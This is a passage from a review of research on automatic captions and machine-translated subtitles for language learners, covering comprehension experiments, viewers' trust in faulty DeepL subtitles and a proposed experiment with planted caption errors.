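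*Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026) found that further training after the initial stage, such as teaching a model to follow instructions, made it better at using context and less likely to default to treating people as men. But translation models built like chatbots did not generally do better on gender than older designs. Training for a particular language may also help. Latxa, a version of Meta's Llama adapted to Basque, followed the real proportions of men and women in each job more closely than the original did, although it still favoured masculine forms. For Spanish, the correlation rose from 0.22 to 0.41 in the larger model.

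## Experiments on learning with uncorrected captions

To test how captioning errors affect learners, researchers show a video with automatic captions to some people and with corrected captions, or none, to others, and then give everyone the same test. Only a handful of these experiments exist. Corrected captions did not lead to significantly better scores than automatic ones in any of them, and in some, the group with automatic captions scored slightly higher. However, nearly all the tests covered the content of the videos rather than the language, and the captions often differed in other ways besides their errors.

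### Automatic and corrected captions compared

Chan and colleagues showed 25 minutes of the MIT economics lecture to first-year students on preparatory courses at an Australian university. Some classes had YouTube's automatic captions (about 69% accurate), some had corrected captions, and some had none. Of the 92 students with usable results, 74 came mainly from Asian countries such as China, India and Vietnam, so most were probably L2 speakers of English. The students answered ten multiple-choice questions about supply and demand before the lecture and 30 afterwards, including the original ten.

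| | No captions | Automatic | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 21 | 34 | 37 |
| Average score on all 30 questions | 43.97% | 42.84% | 38.29% |
| Change on the ten repeated questions, in percentage points | +9.5 | +9.7 | −1.1 |

None of these differences is statistically significant, so chance could plausibly have produced them. The change on the repeated questions came closest, with a p-value of 0.061 against the usual threshold of 0.05. The students' ratings of how much mental effort the lecture took did not differ significantly either.

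Results for machine-generated subtitles were more positive when the subtitles were in the learners' L1. Malakul and Park (2023), in *The effects of using an auto-subtitle system in educational videos*, tested 79 pupils aged 16 and 17 at a school in Bangkok. The pupils watched two English animations about artificial intelligence, each four to five minutes long. One class had Thai subtitles that YouTube produced by speech recognition followed by machine translation, another had subtitles by Thai translators, and a third had none. After each video, the pupils answered five questions in Thai about its content.

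Adjusted for the pupils' English listening ability, the average scores out of ten were 5.56 with automatic subtitles, 4.67 with human ones and 4.18 with none. The automatic group scored significantly higher than the group without subtitles, but not significantly higher than the group with human subtitles (p = 0.07). Subtitles made a significant difference to scores on the first animation but not on the second, which already showed keywords on screen.

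Malakul and Park's figures do not support their further conclusion that automatic subtitles reduced mental effort and increased satisfaction compared with human ones. Neither measure differed significantly between the groups. Pupils without subtitles were the most satisfied, with an average rating of 2.99 out of 4, compared with 2.75 and 2.69 in the other two groups.

Venturini, Vann and colleagues, in *Towards a More Inclusive Learning Environment* (2022), tested whether the effect of captions depends on how well people know the language. They randomly assigned 80 Italian students of English to watch a ten-minute MIT seminar about creole languages with automatic captions, with the university's own captions, or with none. Weaker students understood less with the university's captions than with automatic ones. Among the strongest students, the university's captions seemed slightly better,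 but the difference was not significant.

The finding about weaker students is based on few people, since the average score on the English test was 40 out of 45 and half the students scored 42 or more. The relation between English level and comprehension was not significantly different with either type of caption than with no captions.

*Correcting automatically generated closed captions for online learning materials* (2026) reports the largest of these experiments. The researchers randomly assigned 144 psychology undergraduates to uncorrected, corrected or no captions for 12 sets of lecture recordings, and tested them with 12 quizzes. They had registered their analysis in advance, which guards against trying several analyses and reporting only the most striking one. On average, the type of caption accounted for about 1% of the variation in quiz scores. The paper recommends that universities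 use automatic captions routinely and questions whether correcting them is worth the money, although the students preferred corrected captions.

In a much smaller experiment in Venice, Pucci's *Multi-modality For All* similarly found that caption errors did not stop 16 students from understanding a lecture.

### Speed, layout and class

The captions in these experiments differed in more than their errors. In the economics lecture, the corrected captions were often harder to keep up with, because 32% of them ran at 20 characters per second or faster, compared with 10% of the automatic ones. Errors may have held back the group with automatic captions while speed held back the group with corrected ones, and the test scores cannot separate the two effects.

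Chan and colleagues suggest that students with automatic captions may have stopped reading them and listened instead. This would explain why their scores were so close to those of students without captions. The experiment did not record where students looked, so this explanation is a guess.

The captions in the Thai and Italian experiments also differed in layout. The automatic text appeared word by word, in step with the voice, while the human text appeared in complete blocks. Venturini and colleagues think this is why weaker students did better with automatic captions. Seeing each word as it is spoken helps listeners find where words begin and end. With a two-line block, slow readers have to search for the word being spoken.

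The explanation is plausible, and researchers could easily test it by displaying the corrected transcript word by word too. If scores were then higher with the corrected text than with the automatic text, it would mean that errors had been lowering scores and the automatic text's better layout had hidden the effect.

Assigning whole classes to a condition causes a different problem, because classmates share a timetable and often a teacher, and may have covered a topic that other classes have not. Chan and colleagues divided seven classes among three conditions, so very few classes used each type of caption. Their test before the lecture found no significant difference in the groups' knowledge of economics, but they did not test the students' English. They also excluded 49 of the 141 participants because of incomplete data or mistakes in the procedure. If struggling students were more likely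 to leave a questionnaire unfinished, the results would underrepresent them.

The Thai experiment is more exposed to this problem, since it had one class for each condition and tested the pupils' English beforehand but not their knowledge of the topic. A class that already knew something about artificial intelligence would have scored well with any subtitles. One pupil in the automatic group used knowledge that was not in the video to dispute the marking of an answer. Adjusting for listening ability helps, because the automatic group had the best English on average, but it does not account for knowledge of the topic.

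Randomly assigning individual students, as in the Italian experiment, largely avoids this, as does showing the same people several kinds of captions. Van Gauwbergen, Robert and Schrijver (2025) alternated two kinds of live captions over six two-hour lectures in English for Dutch-speaking students. One kind came straight from a speech recogniser, and the other from respeaking, in which a person repeats the lecturer's words clearly into a recogniser. Such a design compares each student's results under both kinds of captions, but the lectures differ, so an easy lecture can make its captions look better than they are. Researchers can prevent this by showing each lecture with one kind of caption to half the students and with the other kind to the rest.

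### Live captions over a semester

Students have more time to adapt to captions over a course than in a short video. Wang and Chen (2023), in *The role of live transcripts in synchronous online L2 classrooms*, followed 129 Japanese university students through a 15-week academic reading course taught in English on Zoom. All four classes had the same teacher. Two had Zoom's automatic live captions and two did not. The researchers checked the captions from every lecture and found that about 95% of the words were correct. Frequent errors involved the students' Japanese names, specialised terms and sentence boundaries.

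| Class | Average grade out of 80 | Average share of students completing the class activity |
|---|---|---|
| Lower level, no captions | 55.5 | 70% |
| Lower level, live captions | 55.2 | 95% |
| Higher level, no captions | 60.0 | 87% |
| Higher level, live captions | 59.7 | 89% |

Captions made no significant difference to grades at either level. Participation was much higher in the lower-level class that had captions, where at least 90% of students completed the activity every week. In the lower-level class without captions, participation fell to 58% in one week. Wang and Chen suggest that the captions made the lectures easier to follow and so encouraged weaker students to take part. Several students reported using the captions to check instructions they had missed. But each figure comes from a single class, and one class may have been more conscientious. The researchers did not ask the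 students in the class without captions why they had skipped activities.

The grades measure the effect of the captions only indirectly. They came from reading tests, written summaries, reading reports and a final exam, so a student who understood every lecture could still write a poor summary. The researchers left out the vocabulary quizzes because these covered words that students learned outside class. The course therefore provides no evidence about whether students learned words, correctly or incorrectly, from the captions. No class had corrected captions, so the comparison also cannot show how the 5% of wrong words affected grades.

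*Visual attention, perception, and performance of international students in EMI lectures* (2026) also found that live automatic captions helped students less than the researchers had expected. The study examined English-medium instruction (EMI), in which universities teach their subjects in English. International students wore eye-tracking glasses during two simulated one-hour lectures.

### What a null result can show

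A null result, meaning no statistically significant difference, can mean that the captions had the same effect, or that the experiment was too small or its test not sensitive enough to detect a difference. One way to tell is to calculate how large an effect could have gone undetected.

For two groups, the difference that an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly

2.8 × s × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

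where s is the spread of scores within groups (their standard deviation) and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people. In the economics experiment, s was about 13.6 percentage points, and 34 students with automatic captions faced 37 with corrected ones:

2.8 × 13.6 × √(1/34 + 1/37) ≈ 9 percentage points

That is nearly three questions out of 30. The true figure is probably higher, because students in the same class tend to resemble one another and the formula treats them as unrelated.

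Caption errors could do real harm without reaching that level. Suppose the captions showed wrong answers to three of the 30 questions, and each error misled half the students who would otherwise have answered correctly. The average score would fall by at most 1.5 questions, or 5 percentage points, which the experiment would probably have missed.

The comparison between automatic captions and no captions is just as uncertain. The two groups improved by almost exactly the same amount on the ten repeated questions, but the 95% confidence interval (the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data) runs from about 14 points in favour of one group to 14 points in favour of the other. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that automatic captions have no effect.

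The trial with psychology students is more informative. Even if captions made no difference, the average scores of three random groups would differ by chance. If all 144 students took a quiz, chance alone would make the type of caption appear to explain about 2/143, or 1.4%, of the variation in scores. The observed average was about 1%, which is no more than chance would produce. The trial's notes for teachers mention "small but regular errors" in automatic captions. Such errors probably do little to stop students from understanding their lectures if they can follow the lecturer by ear. A beginner in the language is less likely to hear the right word when the caption is wrong.

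These experiments also had little chance of showing that incorrect captions were worse than correct ones, because they found little or no benefit from correct captions. In the economics lecture, corrected captions did no better than no captions. The same was true of the psychology recordings, and in Bangkok the human subtitles had no significant advantage over an unsubtitled video.

Tests of content often show little or no difference between learners who have captions and those who don't. Wang and Chen cite a study by Rodgers and Webb in which 372 Japanese students watched ten episodes of an American television series with or without English captions. Captions significantly improved comprehension in only three episodes. Students may need less help from captions once they know the characters or the lecturer's voice. *Listen or Read?* (Li, 2025) cites an experiment by Pannatier and Bétrancourt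 in which 131 French speakers watched an academic video in English. Comprehension was similar with English captions, French subtitles or no text.

Tests of language can give very different results from tests of content. After watching with bilingual subtitles, Teng's learners could give the meaning of about two in three new words, a score high enough for caption errors to lower it noticeably. Learners can use the pictures, the speaker's voice and general knowledge to answer a question about supply and demand, but these help less in deciding whether English speakers say "scary" or "scaring".

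*YouTube's automatic subtitles in the ESL/ESP classroom* (Parini, 2025) studies the use of these subtitles in teaching English as a second language (ESL) and English for specific purposes (ESP). Parini worked with University of Turin students on marketing and examined whether the subtitles could improve their listening and specialised vocabulary. This practice-based approach is suited to studying how a teacher might use faulty subtitles, but measuring how much the errors affect learning would also require a comparable group with corrected subtitles.

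Finally, the accuracy of the automatic captions differed from experiment to experiment. About 30% of words were wrong in the economics lecture, compared with 5% in the Japanese lectures. The lack of measurable harm at 30% does not show that a 5% error rate is harmless. Students can see that a caption such as "the main kar ships" is nonsense, and may stop reading. Captions that are right 95% of the time are worth reading, so learners may believe the remaining 5%. Total harm could even rise for a while as captions improve, because people rely on them more. None of these experiments tested this by varying the accuracy of the captions. Wang and Chen cite earlier studies suggesting that automatic transcripts need a word error rate below 20% to be useful for language learning, but that threshold does not show how many of the remaining errors learners believe.

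### When the caption contradicts the speech

In one experiment, Li did change captions on purpose, making them contradict the speaker to test whether learners watching a captioned video listen or read. The participants were 64 Chinese university students, 31 at beginner or elementary level (A1–A2) and 33 at an advanced level (C1–C2). Each group watched two videos suited to its level, one with a single speaker and one with several.

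Each video stopped 20 times at the end of a phrase or sentence, and the students had 10 or 15 seconds to write down the last four or five words they had heard. The caption matched the speech at ten of the stops, and Li had added, removed or replaced a word at the other ten.

| The speaker said | The caption read |
|---|---|
| "They were smart and fun." | "They were smart and funny." |
| "You need to tell them the truth." | "You need to tell the truth." |
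| "She lived with us for over 10 years." | "She lived with us for 10 years." |
| "… dirty and a little scary." | "… dirty and a little scaring." |

Li gave a point for reading when a student wrote "funny", evidently following the caption, and a point for listening when a student wrote "fun", following the voice. The results for the 20 altered captions were as follows.

| Students | Wrote the caption's version | Wrote the speaker's version | Neither |
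|---|---|---|---|
| A1–A2 | 53% | 29% | 18% |
| C1–C2 | 34% | 61% | 5% |

Although Li had told the students to prioritize listening and write only what they heard, advanced learners still wrote the caption's version about a third of the time. Both groups followed the captions more when several people were speaking. Elementary students wrote an average of 6.1 of the ten altered captions in the video with several speakers, compared with 4.9 in the video with one speaker. For advanced students, the averages were 3.7 and 3.1.

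The design of the experiment weakens some of these comparisons. The two groups watched different videos, so their level of English may not fully explain the difference between the groups. Everybody watched the single speaker first, so tiredness may explain some of the increase in the second video. Li also changed small words that are hard to hear. In fast speech, "tell them the truth" and "tell the truth" sound almost the same, and a student who missed "them" would have had no reason to doubt the caption. A third group without captions would have shown how many of these words the students could catch by ear alone.

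Still, the experiment shows that a wrong caption can replace what the speaker said in a learner's immediate memory. The errors were much like those of a good speech recogniser, since most of the altered captions were correct English and fitted the context. One exception was "a little scaring", a mistake that learners of English make themselves. Anyone who wrote it had copied the mistake from the screen even though the speaker said the correct word.

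Writing something down a few seconds later does not show that a student has learned it, and Li did not test the students again. They may have forgotten "scaring" by the end of the video. The mismatches might even help some learners. Li cites an experiment by Yue and colleagues (2013) in which moderate differences between a narration and the on-screen text created "desirable difficulties", extra effort that helps people remember. Learners who notice that a caption and a voice disagree may work harder to find out which is right. But the elementary students in Li's experiment probably missed many of the changes, and would not have benefited in this way from the ones they missed.

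### The claim that AI bilingual captions help

None of the experiments that compared automatic and human-made text showed learners two languages at once. Most used English captions, and the Thai experiment used only L1 subtitles. *AI vs. human translation* (2024), a review of research on AI-generated bilingual captions, concludes that their positive effect on English learners is "very obvious" and that AI translation may motivate learners more than human translation does. The experiments did not test either conclusion with bilingual captions.

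The review summarises other people's research and acknowledges a gap in studies of AI-generated captions. To support its conclusion, an experiment would have to show that learners who watched videos with AI-generated bilingual captions did better on a language test than learners with no captions. To support the comparison with human translation, the experiment would also need a third group with captions by a human translator.

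The closest evidence comes from Malakul and Park's study in Bangkok, where pupils with machine-translated subtitles understood more than pupils without subtitles. This result supports using such subtitles to explain a subject when no others are available. However, it comes from one class, two short animations and ten questions about their content, and Malakul and Park did not measure how accurate the subtitles were or whether the pupils' English improved.

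It is reasonable to claim, more cautiously, that learners who would otherwise have no text should gain something from AI-generated bilingual captions. Teng's experiment found that bilingual subtitles help people learn the meanings of words, and current software translates many sentences correctly. It is unknown how much errors in the captions reduce that gain. The review itself warns teachers about cultural terms and new words, which software often mistranslates. Learners may well not know these words yet, which would make them least able to check the translations.

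### An experiment with planted errors

No published experiment seems to have introduced errors into particular words in captions and later tested whether learners had acquired the wrong form or meaning. Li's experiment comes closest, but it ended with the transcription. Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run.

Suppose the learners are Spanish speakers watching an English nature film. The researchers choose 24 words that the learners are unlikely to know, such as "stoat" (*armiño* in Spanish), a small animal related to the weasel. A speech recogniser could easily transcribe it as "goat" (*cabra*). Each word can then appear in four ways.

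| Captions | English line | Spanish line |
|---|---|---|
| Both correct | stoat | armiño |
| Recognition error only | goat | armiño |
| Translation error only | stoat | cabra |
| Recognition error passed on by a cascade | goat | cabra |

The researchers make four versions of the film, so that every word appears in all four caption conditions but each learner sees it in only one. Each learner meets six words in each condition, so the researchers can compare correct and incorrect captions within the same person rather than between classes. Rotating the words also prevents an easy word from favouring one condition. All versions need the same timing, speed and layout. The animal should be out of sight when the narrator names it, or learners will use the picture to correct the caption. An additional group would watch without captions, to show what learners can pick up from the sound and pictures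 alone.

Asking about the 24 words immediately before the film would draw attention to them. The researchers could test the words a few weeks earlier among many others, or replace them with invented words that nobody could already know.

The tests should take place straight after the film and again at least a week later. Learners would hear "stoat" and say what it means, then see the written word and choose between *armiño*, *cabra*, another animal and "I don't know". They would also hear the word and try to spell it. Learning a false meaning is worse than learning none, but ordinary vocabulary scoring gives wrong answers and blanks the same mark. The researchers would therefore count separately how often learners chose *cabra*.

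Some learners would choose *cabra* by guessing, and their answers for words with correct captions can be used to estimate how many. With 120 learners each giving six answers per condition, each condition would produce 720 answers. If learners chose the false meaning in 5% of answers after correct captions and 15% after a translation error, the totals would be 36 and 108. That difference would be easy to detect, even after accounting for the repeated answers from each learner.

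The four conditions may have quite different effects. If learners take a word's meaning mainly from their L1, as the eye-tracking studies suggest, "stoat" above *cabra*, a mistranslation of a correct transcript, should do the most damage because it links a new English word to a false meaning. "Goat" above *cabra*, where a transcription error passes through the cascade into the translation, might do less harm even though both lines are wrong. Many learners already know that "goat" means *cabra*, so they might think they had heard a familiar word and learn nothing about stoats. "Goat" above *armiño* might lead some learners to doubt a word they already knew.

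The researchers should include both elementary and advanced learners, because the two groups behaved so differently in Li's experiment. They could also let half the words appear again later in the film with correct captions, to find out whether one correct example is enough to undo what learners got wrong. The errors should come from current speech recognisers and translation programs, because invented errors may be easier or harder to notice than real ones.

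A null result from this experiment would carry more weight than existing null results, because the words with correct captions would show whether learners were acquiring vocabulary from the film at all. If they learned many of those words but chose the false meanings no more often than chance a week later, teachers would have good reason to worry less about occasional errors. If the false meanings lasted, the researchers would have measured how many errors a learner retains from an hour of viewing. In either case, they would need to give everyone the correct meanings after the final test.

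## What learners notice and trust when subtitles are wrong

A wrong subtitle can teach a learner something false only if the learner believes it. Test scores provide little evidence of belief because they measure what people know after a video, not how they judged each line. Researchers have studied belief more directly by asking viewers to talk while they watch, having people judge translations one at a time, and giving out questionnaires. The results seem to conflict, since learners often believe wrong translations but also tend to think machine translation is worse than it is.

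### Thinking aloud

In *Fatal flaws?*, Qiu and Pym (2024) showed 16 L1 English speakers at the University of Melbourne two short scenes from *Nirvana in Fire*, a Chinese historical drama, with uncorrected English subtitles from DeepL. Nine knew no Chinese and seven were learning it. Five of the learners were taking intermediate courses, and the other two were on a master's programme in translation that requires native or near-native Chinese.

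DeepL translated written Chinese subtitles, and Qiu and Pym kept the original timing, so the clip had no speech recognition or timing errors. It had 18 translation errors. Using the severity levels of the NER and FAR models, they graded six as serious, eight as standard and four as minor. Some subtitles were also very fast, with 17 of the 72 lines running at 20 characters per second or more and the fastest reaching 38.

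In the think-aloud method, people say their thoughts aloud while they do a task. After a short demonstration and some practice, each viewer watched the clip over Zoom while the researchers recorded the screen and the viewer's comments. Viewers could pause, rewind or skip as they would at home. They did not know that a machine had translated the subtitles, and nobody asked them to look for mistakes, because people looking for errors will find more than they would in ordinary viewing. Afterwards they answered four comprehension questions, each about one of the serious errors, and took part in a 10- to 20-minute interview.

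The method can catch a moment of confusion that a viewer would have forgotten by the end of the film. Silence is harder to interpret, because a viewer who says nothing about a line may have believed it, missed it, or noticed a problem and not thought it worth mentioning. For example, DeepL translated the title of the female lead, a princess, as "sheriff". Two viewers assumed the sheriff was a man and took the word to mean the male lead. Qiu and Pym discovered this only because both viewers called him "the sheriff" in their interviews.

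### Ten words, Golden and the man with no hands

Early in the clip, a man asks the price of two things at a market stall, and the subtitles give the answers as "ten words" and "twenty words". The Chinese word is *wen*, an old unit of currency whose character can also refer to words. Eight viewers commented on this error. Three people who knew no Chinese suspected a mistranslation at first, but then decided that the customer was paying with conversation, at ten words for one item. Three of the learners quickly recognised the mistake, and a fourth suggested "yuan", the modern Chinese currency.

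The capital city, Jinling, appeared in the subtitles as "Golden", "Golden Tomb" and "Jinling". When the test asked for the city's name, seven viewers chose one of the wrong versions and only four chose "Jinling". One of the learners had heard "Jinling" on the soundtrack but decided to believe the subtitle, whereas students who followed the text in Li's experiment with altered captions may simply have missed the spoken word.

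The third case involved an idiom that describes a physically weak man as lacking the strength to tie up a chicken. DeepL's translation said that the man "has no hands". One viewer rewound the video to look for a character who had lost his hands. In the test, six people attributed another character's excitement to the missing hands, even though the line had confused them. None of the seven learners chose the right answer, mainly because none of them knew the idiom. One of the translation students replayed the line to work out what was wrong, but hearing the original is little help to someone who doesn't know the idiom.

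| Subject of the question | Correct answers out of 16 |
|---|---|
| "Words" as a price | 15 |
| Name of the capital | 4 |
| The man with "no hands" | 2 |
| Whether two characters are brothers | 3 |

The last question was about *gege*, which can mean an elder brother or, affectionately, an older male friend. DeepL translated it as "brother", which made sense in the scene. One of the three people who answered correctly did so only because they had mixed up which of the two was older.

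Viewers who knew no Chinese scored an average of 1.67 out of 4, and learners scored 1.57. (These averages imply 26 correct answers, but the results reported for individual questions add up to 24.) The similar scores are only weak evidence that knowing some Chinese made no difference, because a test with groups of nine and seven could reliably detect only gaps of about 1.1 points or more. The question about prices was also too easy. "Unit of currency" was the only sensible option, and even the three viewers who had imagined payment in conversation chose it. Reading the options may have corrected their misunderstanding, in which case their answers would not have shown it.

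### Which errors viewers noticed

Viewers noticed or commented on 12 of the 18 errors, including all six serious ones, four of the eight standard ones and two of the four minor ones. Qiu and Pym used a regression to estimate the effects of severity and subtitle speed, each with the other held constant. Each step up in severity raised their measure of noticing by 1.94, and each additional character per second lowered it by 0.26. Both effects were statistically significant. The measure is probably the number of people who noticed an error, in which case each step in severity added about two people. A subtitle would have to run about 7.5 characters per second faster (1.94 / 0.26) to cancel out the effect of one step in severity.

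People probably notice less in fast subtitles because they have less time to compare the words with the scene. They could have paused, but only two paused or went back because of speed, and none did so for the fastest line. A viewer who has barely read a subtitle may not know there was anything to check.

The effect of severity is less certain. Qiu and Pym counted errors that viewers first mentioned in interviews after the comprehension test. That test asked about four of the six serious errors, so it may have prompted some viewers to recognise them. The regression also covers only 18 errors from one clip.

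Serious errors can also be less dangerous to a learner than plausible ones. Qiu and Pym graded "ten words" given as a price and a man described as having "no hands" as serious errors, but both are strange enough to attract attention. "Brother" and "sheriff" fitted what people saw on the screen. A current language model given the whole script would probably translate *wen* correctly. If better programs remove the absurd errors first, the remaining errors will be more like "brother", and learners will have fewer signs that something is wrong.

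Viewers may also notice that a line is odd without blaming the translation. Qiu and Pym point out that when a character seems to talk nonsense, a viewer may think the character is behaving strangely. Kadoma and colleagues similarly found that viewers rated real speakers as less knowledgeable when the captions were faulty.

### Why most viewers kept trusting the subtitles

Ten of the 16 viewers pointed out at least one translation error. Three of the ten said the errors had reduced their trust in the subtitles, and six said they had not. The three who lost trust had found the most errors (six, five and three).

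People might therefore stop trusting subtitles once they have seen enough mistakes. But two of the three were the translation students, who had distrusted the subtitles from the start. One of them expected problems because historical dramas are hard to translate. The two students may have found more errors because they were already suspicious, or because their Chinese was better, and the study cannot separate these explanations.

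Viewers who kept their trust said that the number of errors was acceptable or that they were used to poor subtitles. One explained, "If I'm already invested in it, then it's not going to matter." Qiu and Pym see this as a trade-off in which people put up with doubtful subtitles as long as they enjoy the programme. An unfamiliar setting may make viewers more tolerant, since a puzzling line can seem part of the foreign world. Qiu and Pym also cite Tuominen and colleagues (2023), who found that people accepted lower-quality automatic English subtitles for Finnish news when they really wanted or needed the content.

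The trade-off is plausible, but Qiu and Pym did not test it. To do so, they would have had to vary how enjoyable the programme was or show some people the same scenes with correct subtitles. People are also less likely to abandon a short clip during an experiment than a long series at home.

Learners have another reason to continue, because they can learn from the subtitles that are right. Both translation students distrusted the subtitles as a whole but used the English to understand unfamiliar expressions, such as those for "lunch" and "checking a pulse". They treated the errors as something to detect. This is a sensible way to use unreliable subtitles, but learners must know the language well to tell which lines to use.

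### How much of the language a viewer needs

The number of errors that each kind of viewer pointed out suggests that a little knowledge of a language may not be enough.

| Viewers | People | Errors pointed out | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Chinese | 9 | 11 | 1.2 |
| Intermediate learners | 5 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Translation students | 2 | 11 | 5.5 |

The intermediate learners pointed out fewer errors per person than people who knew no Chinese. There were only five intermediate learners, so this could easily be chance. They may also have been busy listening to the Chinese, or have trusted the subtitles because they were unsure of what they heard, like the learner who heard "Jinling".

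In a much larger study, *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used written translations to test the effect of proficiency. They recruited 452 visitors at a language museum in Washington, D.C. The visitors helped a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps to find a lost item. They read four messages from her in Spanish, each with an English translation. For each message, they judged the translation, chose which of two pictures matched the message, and rated their confidence. They then learned whether they had chosen the right picture.

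The first and last of the four translations were correct, and the middle two contained errors. One message meant "I stepped on letters and signs in many languages", but the translation began "Write letters and signs". The right picture showed a floor with writing on it, and the wrong one showed sticky notes on a wall. Other visitors saw errors that made the English awkward or changed the meaning but did not suggest the wrong picture.

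The table shows whether visitors rated the faulty translations significantly lower than the correct ones.

| Knowledge of Spanish | People | Awkward English | Wrong meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | No | No |
| Some | 353 | Yes | No |
| High | 36 | Yes | Yes |

Visitors who knew some Spanish, by far the largest group, noticed awkward English but did not reliably notice a change of meaning. When an error suggested the wrong picture, visitors with little or no Spanish chose the right one less often, while those who knew Spanish well did not do significantly worse. Visitors' confidence did not vary significantly with the type of error, even when the translation misled them.

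People without Spanish did not notice the awkward English, which is odd because native English speakers had detected it when Xiao and colleagues checked their materials. But the 63 visitors without Spanish were split among three types of error, about 21 for each, so the study may have missed a modest effect. The visitors also rated their own Spanish, and "some" could mean anything from a few words to several years of classes.

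Xiao and colleagues conclude that people who knew no Spanish relied on bad translations because they could not check them, not because they were confident in them. The task may have encouraged this reliance, since everyone had to choose a picture and following the English was the reasonable choice for someone who could not understand the Spanish. A film viewer can instead wait for more information.

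Visitors who had been misled were more likely to say that they compared the Spanish with the English, but comparing did not make those with little Spanish accurate. Bilingual captions encourage the same comparison, and *Second language processing of errors in Korean-to-English machine-translated output* (Chung, 2024) gives another reason to doubt that it will protect learners. In that study, 47 Korean learners of English read Korean sentences and their machine translations, then rated the accuracy of the English on a four-point scale. They found it harder to reject a wrong translation than to accept a correct one, and keeping the Korean sentence in view made errors harder to process.

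Chung's learners read single sentences, and the translation was in their L2, whereas in bilingual captions it is usually in the L1. The effect may differ on video, where viewers have less time and more to look at. In Wang's eye-tracking study, learners with bilingual subtitles often skipped unfamiliar L2 words, and a viewer who does not read both lines cannot notice a contradiction between them.

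### A low opinion of machine translation

Learners show signs of both overtrust (believing a wrong subtitle) and undertrust (doubting a correct one). In *The language learners' reception of fansubs and raw machine-translated subtitles* (Qiu, 2024), 16 L1 English speakers with intermediate or advanced Chinese watched a nine-minute clip from a historical drama. The clip combined raw machine translation with fansubs (subtitles made by fans). The learners often underestimated the quality of the machine translation and assumed that faulty subtitles came from a machine.

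The learners also gained vocabulary, whatever their level. Their gains came from both kinds of subtitles together, so the pilot study cannot show how much they learned from the machine-translated ones or whether they picked up any false meanings. It does show that people can learn from a video containing machine translation even if they have doubts about it.

People can hold a low opinion of machine translation because they notice it mainly when it fails. Viewers have no reason to suspect that a correct, natural subtitle came from a machine, so they credit a human translator, and clumsy subtitles confirm what they already believed. This would explain the pilot's results, and a related experiment offers some support for it.

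In *Can Viewers Identify Raw Machine Translation in Subtitles* (Qiu, 2025), 18 people who knew no Chinese watched a clip with fansubs in one half and DeepL's subtitles in the other. Half of them saw the fansubs first. The full DeepL version had 33 errors and the full fansub version had four. Nobody noticed that the clip had two kinds of subtitles. Seven suspected machine translation, five of whom thought a person had corrected it afterwards, and one thought the researcher had deliberately spoiled the subtitles.

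Qiu then told the viewers that a machine had translated one half and asked which half it was. Thirteen chose correctly, two chose wrongly and three did not know. Some remembered nonsensical phrases such as "House of Thanks", a mistranslation of the family name Xie, whose character can also mean "thank". Others recognised the fansubs by their explanatory notes, so choosing the right half did not always depend on noticing errors. One person said the subtitles were "quite well done for a machine".

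The viewers who suspected machine translation felt less involved in the story, rating their involvement at 5.57 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.95 for the others. The published p-value is below 0.001, but the averages and spreads of the ratings suggest a value of about 0.01, which is still significant. Suspicion may have spoiled the experience, or viewers who were already bored may have paid more attention to the subtitles and so found more faults. The two groups did not differ significantly in whether they wanted to keep watching.

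Qiu's screen recordings also show why researchers cannot use pauses to measure noticing. Eight viewers never paused or rewound. Of the 23 pauses and rewinds Qiu classified, only three were for translation errors, compared with seven for rereading the fans' notes and six for fast subtitles. One of the three errors was a misplaced capital letter that did not affect the meaning.

Training seems to help people identify machine output. Qiu cites an experiment in which Calvo-Ferrer (2023) tested translation students on subtitles by ChatGPT and by human translators. The students tended to attribute poorer subtitles to ChatGPT but had difficulty telling the two apart. Final-year students did better at this than first-year students, but experience with ChatGPT made no difference.

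### When the text sounds right

Learners may miss errors even when their task is to judge the text. Minamitsu, Kanai and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Hierarchy in AI-Assisted Subtitle Translation Paraphrasing Judgments*, studied 27 Japanese university students who used AI tools to make English subtitles from Japanese. The students overlooked basic errors in grammar and sentence structure. Minamitsu and colleagues attribute this to an "objectivity bias", in which fluent AI text seems neutral and authoritative. The students also had trouble detecting implied meanings, and the subtitles sometimes lost cultural details.

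These students were checking English, their L2, so some of the errors may have been beyond their knowledge of grammar. To show that the fluency of AI text caused the problem, researchers would need to give comparable students the same mistakes in less fluent text, or tell them that another student had written the text. This was a qualitative case study, which is better suited to describing how students make decisions than to isolating a cause.

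Knowing the subtitle's language well does not fully protect learners from errors either. *Machine translation literacy and undergraduate students in applied languages* (Loock and Léchauguette, 2021) gives an example from DeepL's French translation of an English newspaper article. In the translation, a queue is barely longer than the one in Paris, but the article meant that it was nothing like a typical Paris queue. The sentence is correct French, so a reader has to check the English to find the error.

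Omissions can be even harder to notice. Loock and Léchauguette cite earlier work by Loock in which translation programs left out between 3.5% and 10% of English adverbs ending in "-ly" when translating into French. If "The guide reluctantly agreed" becomes *Le guide a accepté*, the French is still a complete sentence, so a learner would notice the omission only by hearing or reading "reluctantly" and looking for it in the translation.

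### What learners report in questionnaires

Researchers often use questionnaires to ask learners about captions because think-aloud sessions take too long for large groups. *Automatically Generated Subtitles and Closed Captions* (Bumber and Toffoli, 2025) surveyed 28 chemical and process engineering students in compulsory English classes about their use of automatic captions and subtitles and their views on AI errors. The students used the captions and subtitles quite independently, and Bumber and Toffoli divided them into three learner profiles based on their answers.

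The profiles suggest that students in one class may need different advice. But the study sorted only 28 students into three profiles, an average of about nine in each, so the same questions might produce different profiles in another class. Bumber and Toffoli present the study as exploratory.

Learners use "hallucinations" for AI errors in general, not only for invented text. A student who reports seeing many hallucinations could mean invented sentences, misheard names or clumsy translations.

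A questionnaire is a reasonable way to find out whether learners turn captions on, why they do so, and what they say they do after noticing a mistake. Pucci asked L2 speakers of English about their habits with captions and subtitles. But learners cannot report errors they did not notice. Suppose an advanced learner and a beginner watch a video with 40 caption errors, and the advanced learner notices 25 while the beginner notices five. The beginner will probably rate the captions higher, despite missing 35 errors. Satisfaction could then be highest among the learners most misled by the captions.

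Opinions of subtitles don't show how well the subtitles work, either. The psychology students who preferred corrected captions did no better in quizzes with them. *A Reception Study of Machine Translated Subtitles for MOOCs* (Hu, O'Brien and Kenny, 2020) compared raw machine translations, corrected machine translations and human translations of online courses at two Chinese universities. Viewers did better overall with the corrected machine translation than with the raw version, while those with human translations did worst on some measures. Yet most viewers had a positive attitude whichever kind they saw, according to Qiu's summary of the experiment.

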